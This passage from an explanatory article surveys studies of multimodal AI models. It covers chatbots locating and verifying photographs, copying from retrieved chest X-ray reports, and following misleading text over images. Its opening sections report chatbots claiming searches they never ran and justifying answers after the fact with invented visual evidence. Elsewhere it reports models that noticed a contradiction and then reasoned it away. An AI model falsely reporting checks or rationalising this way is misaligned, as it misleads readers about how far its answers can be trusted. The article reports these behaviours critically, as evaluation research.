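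Systems other than Copilot do this too. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate scenes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a street-level picture was taken. The models had no tools, but their explanations cited Google Maps, Google Street View and Google Earth. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted blurry lettering on a bus stop as part of the name of a Ukrainian town and added, "A search on Google Maps confirms this exact location." The scene was in Ukraine, so the answer had at least the country right, even though the search was invented. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the checks described in its explanation took place.

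A false report of checking misleads more than a wrong guess because a sensible reader trusts a checked answer more. Suppose a reader gives a bare guess even odds of being right, and a real search confirms a right answer nine times in ten and a wrong answer one time in ten. One confirmation raises the odds to 9 to 1, and three independent confirmations raise them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the chatbot ran none of the searches, the odds are still even, but the reader can't tell this from the text. The reader also has less reason to run a reverse image search, which would probably have exposed the error, because the chatbot appears to have run three already.

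Readers can't establish whether a chatbot ran a search by asking it. After the test by 澎湃新闻, ChatGPT said it hadn't used Google Earth to match the terrain in three dimensions, but without a record of its tool calls, readers can't confirm that admission either.

Even an explanation that mentions no tools may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues found that in the weaker explanations, models went straight to a conclusion and then listed features to justify it, sometimes including road signs or buildings that weren't in the picture. The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those of three expert players, scoring the overlap from 0 to 100. The experts' reasons averaged about 57 when compared with one another. GPT-5 named the right country for 88% of the scenes, but its reasons scored only 42 against the experts'.

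As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the city and country but no picture and asked it for reasons. It scored 18. Four smaller models that received the picture scored 22 to 29, so their explanations were only slightly closer to the experts' than those based on the place name alone. Experts can notice different things in the same scene, so a low score doesn't prove that a reason is false. Still, the baseline shows that a model can easily write plausible visual evidence for an answer it already has.

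### Real photographs called AI-generated

All ten photographs were real, but every model called at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. The stated reason was often that no news organization had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a published Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy at Reuters, AP, Getty or other reputable outlets. It added that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real.

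A failed search is evidence of a fake only if the search would probably have found a real picture. A search based on a description often wouldn't, because many pages fit the same words and it may miss the right one. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) notes that reverse image search also often returns nothing for news images. It proposes instead matching a picture to related news articles and inferring its date and place from them.

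Text searches can find a video's original source more often than image searches. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) submitted 16 frames from each altered or misleading video to Google Lens, which found the original source for 26% of the videos. Repeated text searches found up to 60%. Search engines index titles and descriptions, but they don't reliably index frames from the middle of a video. If a chatbot finds no match for a still from a video, that is therefore very weak evidence about whether the video is real.

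Some chatbots also changed their verdict with the file, calling a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse. The event and its press coverage were the same for both files.

Newer models less often mistake genuine photographs for AI-made ones when they judge by the picture alone. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and AI models on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or edited images, many of them about public affairs and conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol called 1.7% of the genuine photographs AI-made and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.6%, compared with 16.6% for MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model.

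These models received no search results, so they couldn't mistake a failed search for evidence. That may explain part of the difference from the Tow Center's results, though the models and photographs also differed. A model can also make few false accusations because it tends to accept pictures as real. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized fewer than half of the AI-made or edited images. The older error still occurs, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call footage of the market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated after Full Fact had published its fact check.

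### Locating unpublished photographs

Reverse image search is much less useful for unpublished photographs, and chatbots have an advantage there. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using online evidence, ran 500 tests in June 2025 with 25 of its own holiday photographs. Some showed road signs or distinctive buildings, and others open countryside. Staff scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how accurately and specifically it identified the place. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and o3 and o4-mini also beat Google Lens, though Lens did better than most of the other models.

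Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round two months later. The group left out five photographs because it had published them in the meantime. Google's AI Mode now came first, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 had the most correct answers, and o4-mini-high rejected real pictures more often than any other chatbot. The two tasks probably reward different abilities, since an occasional reverse image search helps with a press photograph that is already online but not with a private holiday picture.

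One holiday picture shows a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the first round, many models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. That wheel stands on a pier, so the dunes should have counted against the answer. As with the Venice Beach shirt, the models gave more weight to one striking detail than to the rest of the scene. GPT-5 placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

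A person can often check a clue even when the chatbot's conclusion is unreliable. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read the out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. A fact-checker can look up the same signs on a street map. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told CJR that chatbots help him interpret details he might not immediately catch. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, described the reasoning as "just a first draft" that may contain a clue worth verifying. He also warned that people without some expertise can't tell when a chatbot is making things up.

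### Results from newer models

The Tow Center's figures are for models from mid-2025, and the best models have since become much better at finding where a photograph was taken. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave a new group of models 52 unpublished photographs, many harder than before, and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

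In November 2026, 澎湃新闻 published results for ten photographs from its staff's phones, each from a different country. The locations guessed by ChatGPT with GPT-6 had a median error of 0.39 kilometres, compared with a benchmark of 151 kilometres for top GeoGuessr players. It was within one kilometre on six pictures but more than 25 kilometres off on three. Gemini's free version placed a Los Angeles street in Japan, although the picture included a bus stop sign and a landmark and the staff had rated it the easiest of the ten. The test used few pictures and ran only once.

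The newer systems still search by description. In a seaside photograph from Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier, then found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at a bay called Bahía Porvenir. It cited the decree as evidence that the bay had the kind of structures seen in the picture. That makes the bay a reasonable candidate, but many bays have piers, and confirming the match would require comparing the photograph with pictures of Bahía Porvenir.

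These tests didn't require a date or a photographer, so they can't show how often a chatbot from late 2026 would meet the Tow Center's full standard. But in Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT and three Gemini models did get a date wrong, saying that a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 showed the march of the same name in May 2026. A search for the name would find reports of both.

Giving GPT-5.5 tools for searching, reading sources and comparing images improved the evidence in its answers more than their accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked it whether the situations shown in 1,527 images were factually accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over accurate and inaccurate images, was 75.9% from the picture alone and 78.1% with the tools. The share of answers that gave a user enough evidence to confirm them, by a strict standard, rose from 3.7% to 50.5%.

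## Chest X-ray reports copied from other patients

Outsiders rarely know what text Google Lens or Grok retrieved, so they often can't tell a copied caption from a guess. In an experiment, researchers can choose the retrieved text and compare it with the answer. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays in *When Retrieval Hurts*. They gave a vision-language model one patient's X-ray along with radiologists' reports on other patients, then counted how often the other patients' diseases appeared in the model's report.

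Each retrieved report correctly described its own patient, much as the text about horehound correctly described horehound, whereas the captions on the Dover video were false.

A hospital with few radiologists could use this kind of retrieval to adapt a general model to its own patients, supplying old reports instead of retraining the model. Retrieval can also reduce errors. In *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that similar images and their text helped medical models judge whether a given finding was present in a new X-ray. Those judgments could then help correct a draft report.

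### Three reports for every X-ray

Idoko and colleagues took 500 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. They gave the model 100 examinations from 27 patients to report on and used 400 from 99 other patients as the pool to search, so the search could never return a report on the same patient.

A program called BioMedCLIP converted each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point in the same direction, and less when they diverge. For each new X-ray, the system found the three most similar examinations in the pool and added their reports to the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, wrote the new reports.

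LLaVA-1.5 wrote three reports on each X-ray. It had only the image for the first, and the image plus the three nearest reports for the second. For the third, the researchers replaced the nearest reports with ones that shared no disease with the patient.

To score the results, the researchers used CheXbert, a program that reads a report and marks 14 labels, such as edema (fluid in the lungs) or fracture, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. For example, it marks "no fracture" as negative. The researchers counted only positive labels as findings. An earlier labelling program used different label names for the generated and original reports, so a generated "pulmonary edema" never matched the original label "Edema" and always counted as a hallucination. Using CheXbert on every report fixed this.

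Let F(*y*) be the set of findings in the generated report, F(*r*₁), F(*r*₂) and F(*r*₃) those in the three retrieved reports, and F(*y*ref) those in the radiologist's own report on the X-ray, which serves as the reference. The retrieval-induced hallucinations are the findings in

*H* = [F(*y*) ∩ (F(*r*₁) ∪ F(*r*₂) ∪ F(*r*₃))] \ F(*y*ref)

*H* is the set of retrieval-induced hallucinations, which are findings that appear in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the reference. Suppose the retrieved reports mention edema and a fracture, the radiologist found nothing wrong, and the model reports edema and pneumonia. Edema belongs to *H*. Pneumonia is also unsupported, but it can't have come from the retrieved reports. The induced rate is the share of examinations in which *H* contains at least one finding.

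The researchers also calculated clinical F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's findings that are in the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference findings that the model reported:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the radiologist found edema and an enlarged heart, and the model reported edema, pneumonia and a fracture, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. A perfect report scores 1.

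### Better scores and more invented findings

| Text supplied with the X-ray | Clinical F1 | Any unsupported finding | Retrieval-induced hallucination | Copied span of eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Three nearest reports | 0.402 | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Three mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Ordinary retrieval doubled clinical F1. In 55 of the 100 examinations, it led the model to report a real finding that the model had missed with the image alone. But retrieval also raised the share of reports with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. A hospital that looked only at F1 would have judged retrieval a clear success.

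The higher score doesn't mean that the model read the X-rays better. On average, the retrieved reports covered 60% of an abnormal patient's findings, and about 27% of the diseases they named were correct. Putting those two averages into the formula gives an F1 of roughly 0.38, so a system that simply copied every retrieved finding might have scored almost as well as LLaVA-1.5 did. (This is only a rough comparison, because the averages don't cover exactly the same examinations.)

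The 0% in the first row of the table is true by definition, since a model that receives no reports can't copy from them. Chance is a fairer baseline, because three reports can mention many common findings and a model that invents a finding may happen to pick one of them. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports that LLaVA-1.5 had written from the image alone with the reports it would have received under retrieval. An unsupported finding matched by coincidence in 18% of cases, for both the nearest and the mismatched reports. Chance can therefore explain about 18 of the 76 percentage points under ordinary retrieval, leaving 58.

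This control may be slightly too low, because reports written from the image alone contained few findings, and a report with more findings is more likely to match something by accident.

The copied wording is much less likely to be due to chance. Of the reports written with ordinary retrieval, 95% contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference. The median length of the longest copied passage was 17 words, and the maximum was 70. None of the reports written from the image alone contained such a passage, so these weren't just stock phrases found in every radiology report.

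Some of the copied passages described another patient's body or medical history. They included "right breast is absent", "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" and "right sided PICC line tip is in the cavoatrial junction", which gives the position of a tube in a vein near the heart. CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so the 76% doesn't include such errors.

Examination 51856263 shows how much the answer depended on the accompanying reports. The radiologist had reported no disease, and LLaVA-1.5 correctly reported none from the image alone. Given the same image with the three nearest reports, it added a lung lesion that only those reports mentioned. With the mismatched reports, it listed six unsupported findings. In 67 of the 100 examinations, the model likewise reported no unsupported findings from the image alone but at least one with the mismatched reports.

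### Why normal X-rays retrieved abnormal cases

For 28 of the 100 patients' examinations, the reference report described no disease. For 24 of these, at least one of the three nearest reports described an abnormal X-ray. A model that copies the reports it receives will then report disease in healthy people. Idoko and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary scans and referrals, especially where few specialists are available to check the reports.

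Their explanation is that similarity between X-rays mostly reflects anatomy and the way the image was taken. For example, two people of the same build, X-rayed from the same angle on the same machine, can have almost identical X-rays even if one has a small lesion. Most of the pixels show ribs, heart and lungs, and only a few show the disease.

The figure of 24 out of 28 doesn't establish this on its own, because it also depends on how many patients in the pool are sick. If 72% of the pool was abnormal, like the X-rays the model had to report on, three reports picked at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³), or for about 27 of the 28 normal X-rays. The real search did so for 24, which is slightly better. Even if the pool had equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases, random picks would include an abnormal one 88% of the time. So part of the problem comes from retrieving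 three reports from a pool with many sick patients. This fits the researchers' advice that hospitals pay attention to the balance of normal cases in the archive.

Other studies give more direct evidence that disease has little influence on image similarity. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used an X-ray's embedding to identify which of 15 companies had made the scanner, and was right 86% of the time. How closely different models agreed about an X-ray depended more on its source dataset and angle of view than on the medical findings.

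Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, tested similarity search on CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. For each scan, they assembled 100 others, only one of which had the same abnormality. The best of five models placed that scan among its ten nearest matches 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet when small classifiers trained on the same model's output compared a scan with an abnormality to one without, they scored the abnormal one higher 87% of the time. The model's output therefore contained information about the abnormalities, but that information had little effect on overall similarity.

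*Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. An embedding with 512 numbers can vary in 512 independent directions, but in one CT model, two directions accounted for 90% of the variation between scans. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, and those two contained almost no information about disease. A classifier using only those two scored 0.552, where 0.5 is guessing, while one using the half of the directions with the least variation scored 0.746.

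### Filtering by similarity and by disease

Idoko and colleagues found that the similarity between a patient's X-ray and its nearest match didn't predict whether retrieval would cause harm. They had designed a component to discard retrieved reports whose X-rays weren't similar enough, and they checked the similarity score before building it. The nearest match had an average similarity of 0.944 in examinations where retrieval induced a false finding and 0.941 in those where it didn't. All the nearest matches scored between 0.860 and 0.979, so almost every X-ray had a neighbour that looked very similar.

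They also divided the examinations into four equal groups by how similar the nearest match was. From the least similar group to the most similar, the induced rates were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. The group with the closest matches had the highest rate, so a stricter similarity threshold would probably not have helped.

*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cuts off the list of retrieved reports where the similarity score drops sharply from one report to the next. Idoko and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their results give reason to doubt it, since a report can rank above the drop and still describe the wrong disease.

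They then tried filtering by agreement on disease. If *T* is the set of the patient's findings and *L* the set in a retrieved report, their agreement is

*J* = |*T* ∩ *L*| / |*T* ∪ *L*|

*J* is the number of findings the two sets share divided by the number of distinct findings in the two sets combined. If the patient has edema and an enlarged heart, and the retrieved report mentions edema and a fracture, *J* is 1/3. A filter that requires a *J* of at least 0.2 keeps the report, and one that requires at least 0.4 discards it.

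| Filter | Reports kept, out of three | Unsupported findings left in them | Patient's findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Only the most similar report | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| *J* of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| *J* of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |
| No finding that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0 | 27% |

The figures are averages per examination. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing useful coverage. Keeping only the most similar report removed slightly fewer of these findings and cut the coverage almost in half.

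However, this filter used the true labels, taken from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. A hospital that already had this report wouldn't need the model to write one. Using the true labels also guarantees part of the result, because an unsupported finding is one that's missing from the reference, and the filter discards reports that disagree with it. For a healthy patient, *J* is zero for every abnormal report, so the filter rejects them all. The coverage figure is better evidence, because a filter could easily have thrown out the helpful reports along with the harmful ones.

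The test was also a simulation: the researchers counted the findings in the reports that each filter kept, but didn't have LLaVA-1.5 write new reports from them. When they replaced the true labels with the findings in the model's own image-only report, coverage fell to 16%, because that report missed so much. They concluded that the filter needs a separate classifier trained on chest X-rays.

*LaB-RAG* (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024) uses small classifiers to predict labels from the X-ray, then keeps only reports with exactly the same set of positive labels. A language model writes the new report from those reports and the predicted labels, without receiving the X-ray. Using the labels in both the filter and the prompt raised clinical F1 for the findings section by about 11% over plain retrieval. True labels would have raised it further, so the classifiers' mistakes still limited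 the score. A wrong label will retrieve reports that agree with it. *MARCH* (2026), a system for CT scans, includes a similar option that matches reports by 18 predicted abnormalities.

### Limits of the experiment

Idoko and colleagues describe their work as a pilot. The 100 examinations came from only 27 patients, so they provide less independent evidence than examinations of 100 different people would. Each of the four similarity groups had 25 examinations, so the gap between 60% and 84% amounts to six reports. The data rule out a strong link between similarity and harm, but a weak one could exist. A pool larger than the 400 examinations from 99 people used here would probably also contain better matches.

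The choice of model matters more. LLaVA-1.5 had no special training in radiology and missed most of the reference findings in every condition. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) reports that when LLaVA-1.5 had only the image, it classified chest X-rays correctly as normal or abnormal 50% of the time. That is no better than chance, so the model had no basis for rejecting a report that didn't match the image.

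The reference report is also an imperfect substitute for the X-ray. A radiologist may leave out a minor finding visible in the image, and if the model mentions it, the scoring counts it as a hallucination. The same happens when the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" and the model writes "pneumonia", because CheXbert marks the first as uncertain and only positive labels count. Such errors make the exact percentages less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain why unsupported findings became so much more common with retrieval, since the references were the same in all three conditions.

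### Models trained on medical images

The effect may be smaller in models trained to write reports with retrieved text in their input. The comparison is rough because none of the studies of such models measured retrieval-induced hallucination as Idoko and colleagues define it.

Liang and colleagues trained a CT reporting model that can request a few retrieved sentences as it writes. During training, 70% of the reports came with well-chosen sentences and 30% with ordinary search results, so that the model would also learn to handle imperfect text. Retrieval raised its clinical F1 from 0.462 to 0.480. The researchers also tried inserting retrieved sentences at fixed intervals. One interval raised the score to 0.494, and the shortest lowered it to 0.453, so too much retrieved text did this model little harm. But those sentences came from an ordinary search, so the result doesn't show how the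 model would handle deliberately mismatched reports, which cut LLaVA-1.5's F1 to about a fifth of its image-only level. Liang and colleagues' score also covers only 18 abnormalities, so it wouldn't reveal whether the model had copied another patient's surgical history.

*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off that Idoko and colleagues found, but on a much smaller scale. Fan, Wang and colleagues trained their system on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Adding retrieval alone raised clinical F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. The complete system also adjusts the weight given to the image and the text in each case and predicts the patient's diseases separately. Its hallucination rate was 39.1%, lower than the 41.5% of the version without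 any of these additions.

That improvement was less convincing on X-rays from another hospital. Two physicians reviewed reports on 22 examinations from Dalian, China, and found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of the complete system's reports and all 22 of the basic version's. The complete system made unsupported comparisons with earlier X-rays in 9 reports, compared with 20 for the basic version, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7, compared with 15. These results are preliminary because there were so few cases and no formal blinded review.

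Training on medical images isn't enough by itself. *RULE* (2024) looked at questions about MIMIC-CXR images that a medical model had answered incorrectly with retrieved text. In 58.69% of these, the paper attributes the error to over-reliance on that text. Xia and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical relative of LLaVA-1.5, a noisy image of a different case in place of the correct one. Among the questions it then got wrong, 55% became right when it received reports retrieved for the original image. The right answers must have come from the reports, because the image no longer contained them. (Medical models can also describe scans that nobody has supplied, but there the account comes from the question and the model's training.)

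Newer and more capable models can make the same kind of mistake. Restrepo and colleagues replaced the text accompanying each X-ray with a report on another patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 76% to 28% for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and from 83% to 18% for GPT-5. This test presented the report as the patient's own, so relying on it was more reasonable than relying on a report about another patient with a similar case.

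In a separate test, the researchers added five earlier reports, mostly on other parts of the body. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 84%. This suggests that GPT-5 is better at ignoring irrelevant text. But the input still included the patient's current report, so GPT-5 could have found the right answer there without using the X-ray. Neither test shows how often GPT-5 would copy from similar patients' reports when writing a new one.

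Some of the copying can be prevented by changing what the system retrieves. In *RA-RRG*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) broke old reports into short phrases and removed any comparison with an earlier examination. When their system retrieved whole sentences, 73% of its reports contained the word "unchanged", although it had nothing to compare its one image with. When it retrieved the short phrases, 0.03% did.

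False findings were harder to remove. GPT-4o turned the retrieved phrases into a finished report without receiving the X-ray, so it could not check them against the image. The phrases had a clinical F1 of 0.588 before GPT-4o rewrote them and 0.585 afterwards. About 48% of the positive findings in the finished reports were still wrong.

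## When written text contradicts the picture

Everyday photographs are a fairer test than X-rays of whether a model relies more on text than on an image, because most models can answer simple questions about everyday photographs from the image alone. Researchers can ask such a question, add a sentence containing a false answer, and check whether the model's answer matches the sentence or the photograph.

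*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, March 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind. The ten models tested date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the design is a good introduction to the problem.

### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues collected 5,500 questions with known answers. A thousand were about everyday photographs, a thousand about documents, a thousand about mathematical figures, and 2,500 about which brand a web page belonged to. Each question came in three versions, each accompanied by a different text. For a photograph of a pizza, the question was which green vegetable was on it, and the answer was pepper. The matching text mentioned "green pepper slices", the corrupted text mentioned "green broccoli florets", and the irrelevant text was a Wikipedia passage about a Kentucky politician. Each text was preceded by a warning to the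 model that the text might contain errors.

To find out which source a model followed, the researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text. They kept the cases where those two answers differed, then looked at the answer the model gave when it had both. If *p*txt is the share of these answers that follow the text and *p*img the share that follow the image, the text preference ratio is

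TPR = *p*txt / (*p*txt + *p*img)

Suppose that 60 of 100 conflicting answers follow the text, 25 follow the image and 15 match neither. The ratio is 60/85, or 0.71.

These are the results for some of the models on VQAv2, the set of everyday photographs:

| Model | Accuracy with the image alone | Accuracy with corrupted text added | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 0.86 |
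| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 0.10 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, even with the warning. GPT-4o lost about eight percentage points, and Claude Sonnet's accuracy didn't fall.

Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o have almost the same ratio, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy. The ratio can miss such a drop because it leaves out answers that match neither the text nor the image. If 20 answers in 100 follow the text, 49 follow the image and 31 match neither, the ratio is only 20/69, or 0.29, even though 51 answers don't match the image. A low ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figure.

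The brand questions are closest to a practical risk, because phishers imitate real companies' pages and control the HTML of the imitations. When the HTML contained a false brand name, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, even though it also had a screenshot of the page. GPT-4o stayed at about 89%.

### What made the effect larger or smaller

Larger models followed the text less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio fell from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 0.74 at 13 billion and 0.68 at 34 billion, which is still high. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, followed the text more often when it came before the image. Models also followed text on the same topic as the question more often than unrelated text, even when the on-topic text contained nothing useful. This is a problem for retrieval systems because they select text for its relevance.

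Telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy with corrupted text only slightly, from 28.7% to 34.3%. Further training on 1,000 examples, some with false text, raised it to 71.3% but lowered the model's accuracy with text that matched the image from 92.3% to 87.6%.

Deng and colleagues suggest that models may prefer text because their training data is unbalanced. Vision-language models are built on language models, so they learn from many more text-only examples (*N*) than examples with images (*M*). Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove an upper bound on a model's expected error for each kind of data. The bound includes the term *M*/(*N* + *M*) × ε for text-only data and *N*/(*N* + *M*) × ε for data with images, where ε reflects how far a model's errors on the two kinds of data can differ. With nine text-only examples for every example with an image, ε has a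 weight of 0.1 in the text-only bound and 0.9 in the image bound, so the guarantee is much weaker for images.

A weaker guarantee doesn't prove worse performance, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. The theorem also doesn't address conflicts between text and images. A model could make more mistakes with images than with text and still follow the image when the two disagree. Claude Sonnet, which presumably also learned from far more text than images, had a ratio of only 0.10.

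### False claims written on videos

Videos on TikTok or Instagram often carry a line of text that tells viewers what they are looking at. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports how such text affects eleven current models, including two of Google's Gemini models and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

They built 5,063 multiple-choice cases from 2,811 videos. Each model answered each question three times, with no added claim, with an accurate claim on screen, and with a misleading claim that changed a single fact. In one video, a man in a green T-shirt uses tongs to put a large shellfish on a grill. The misleading claim attributes this to a red-haired woman in white, who is one of the answer options. Unlike Deng and colleagues, the researchers gave no warning that the text might be wrong.

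Without an added claim, the models were right 90.1% of the time on average. Accurate claims raised this to 98.5%, and misleading ones lowered it to 51.9%. Misleading claims changed 42.8% of the originally correct answers to the false answer in the claim, and only 0.6% to any other wrong answer. If the text had merely distracted the models, the new errors would have spread across the other options.

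Gemini 3.1 Pro switched least often, in 23.4% of cases, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 26.5%. The other nine models switched in 44% to 53%. Size made no clear difference this time. The five open Qwen3.5 models range from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, and all of them switched in 44% to 48% of cases. The kind of fact mattered more. Models switched 72% of the time on whether an event happened or succeeded, but only 8% on what the whole video was about. An event may last only a second or two, while the subject is visible throughout.

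Many models detected the contradiction but still followed the claim. In one example, the question was what time a phone alarm was set for. The phone showed 07:05, but the added text gave 07:04. Qwen3.5-Plus noted the discrepancy in its written reasoning, then concluded that an alarm set for 07:04 could still be ringing at 07:05. Zhu and colleagues examined 300 explanations of switched answers from three models. Of these, 138 acknowledged a conflict, and 119 of those explained it away.

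Some switches may have happened because the model misinterpreted the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash read the word on a revolving door correctly, then reasoned that the question was probably about the added text. The researchers had tried to prevent this by rewriting ambiguous questions. For example, "What is the price?" could refer to a price in the added text, so they would ask about the price on the shelf tag instead.

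### Separating the conflict from the answer

Zhu and colleagues also built a remedy called DEAR, which needs no further training. It uses the same model in separate steps:

1. The model checks the video for conflicting accounts of the fact in question, without the answer options. If it finds none, the original video goes straight to the last step.
2. If it finds a conflict, the model decides which account is less relevant or credible, and software blacks out that part of the video. The instructions don't favour images over text.
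3. The model answers the question from the edited video in a fresh conversation, with no record of the conflict.

The researchers tested DEAR with three models on 500 videos. It raised accuracy with misleading claims from 47–64% to 82–85% and left accuracy with correct claims at about 98%. Asking a model to review its own answer in the same conversation never raised accuracy with misleading claims above 70%. Most of DEAR's improvement came from blacking out the rejected evidence. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 52.4% when it went through the first two steps but answered from the unedited video, compared with 85.2% with the full method. DEAR requires two or three model calls per question.

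*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested a related method on 499 strange images, each paired with a false sentence describing something more ordinary. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received the image and the sentence together, and 84.2% when it first described the image without the sentence and then weighed the two in a second step.

The gain depended heavily on the model and the text. Qwen3-Instruct's score fell from 77.8% to 68.0% with the two-step method. Google's Gemini wrote the original false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% even without the two-step method. A model's score for how strongly it follows text can therefore change a great deal with the wording.

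### Misspelled signs in a matching scene

A shop sign or road sign is part of the picture, so describing the picture correctly includes reading the sign correctly. The rest of the scene can mislead the model into misreading the text. Grok may have made this kind of mistake when it misread the lettering on a fake picture of a missile as a common Iranian slogan.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, tested whether vision-language models transcribe misspelled words as written. They used 781 AI-generated scenes that contain a misspelled word, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. They marked the word with a red box and asked 15 models to return only the text inside it. Every model sometimes gave the normal spelling instead. The best, a Gemini 3.1 Flash, did so in 8.5% of the images, and the worst, InternVL3-38B, did so in 58.5%.

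A model could make this correction simply because "dolphin" is a common word. To measure the effect of the scene, Cheng and colleagues replaced everything outside the red box with grey for four of the models. In a separate test, they cropped the image to the sign. The table shows how often each model corrected the spelling:

| Model | Whole image | Surroundings replaced with grey | Cropped to the sign |
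|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 11.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 24.3% | 7.6% |

The letters were identical in the first two conditions, so the surroundings must have influenced the answers. Cropping often helped more, but it can also enlarge small lettering, so the scene alone doesn't explain that gain. Grey also removes clutter and other nearby writing, so in a further test the researchers placed the same patch of text in two different scenes. On average, eleven models corrected the spelling in 11.2% of cases when the scene suggested the normal word and in 6.9% when it suggested a code to copy exactly. The difference was smaller but in the same direction. The corrections that remain without a scene probably come from expectations the models learned in training.

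Blurring the sign made corrections more frequent in all 15 models, with GPT-5.5's rate rising from 19.5% to 40.2%. Relying on the scene is more defensible when the sign is blurred, because a person who can't make out a letter would also guess from the surroundings. The errors on clear signs are harder to excuse, since models could often read the same letters correctly when the scene was removed.

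More reasoning didn't help either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering wrongly corrected 37.9% of the words, while the version that answers directly wrongly corrected 19.5%. For a sign reading "uher", the reasoning version's output repeated the printed letters, expressed doubt about them and gave the answer "usher". The largest Qwen3-VL models showed no such difference.

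Cheng and colleagues chose these images to provoke errors, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary street signs. The results still show that models don't always favour writing over the rest of a picture. On these signs, the scene and a familiar word together influenced the models more than the actual writing did.

### The same passage as text and as an image

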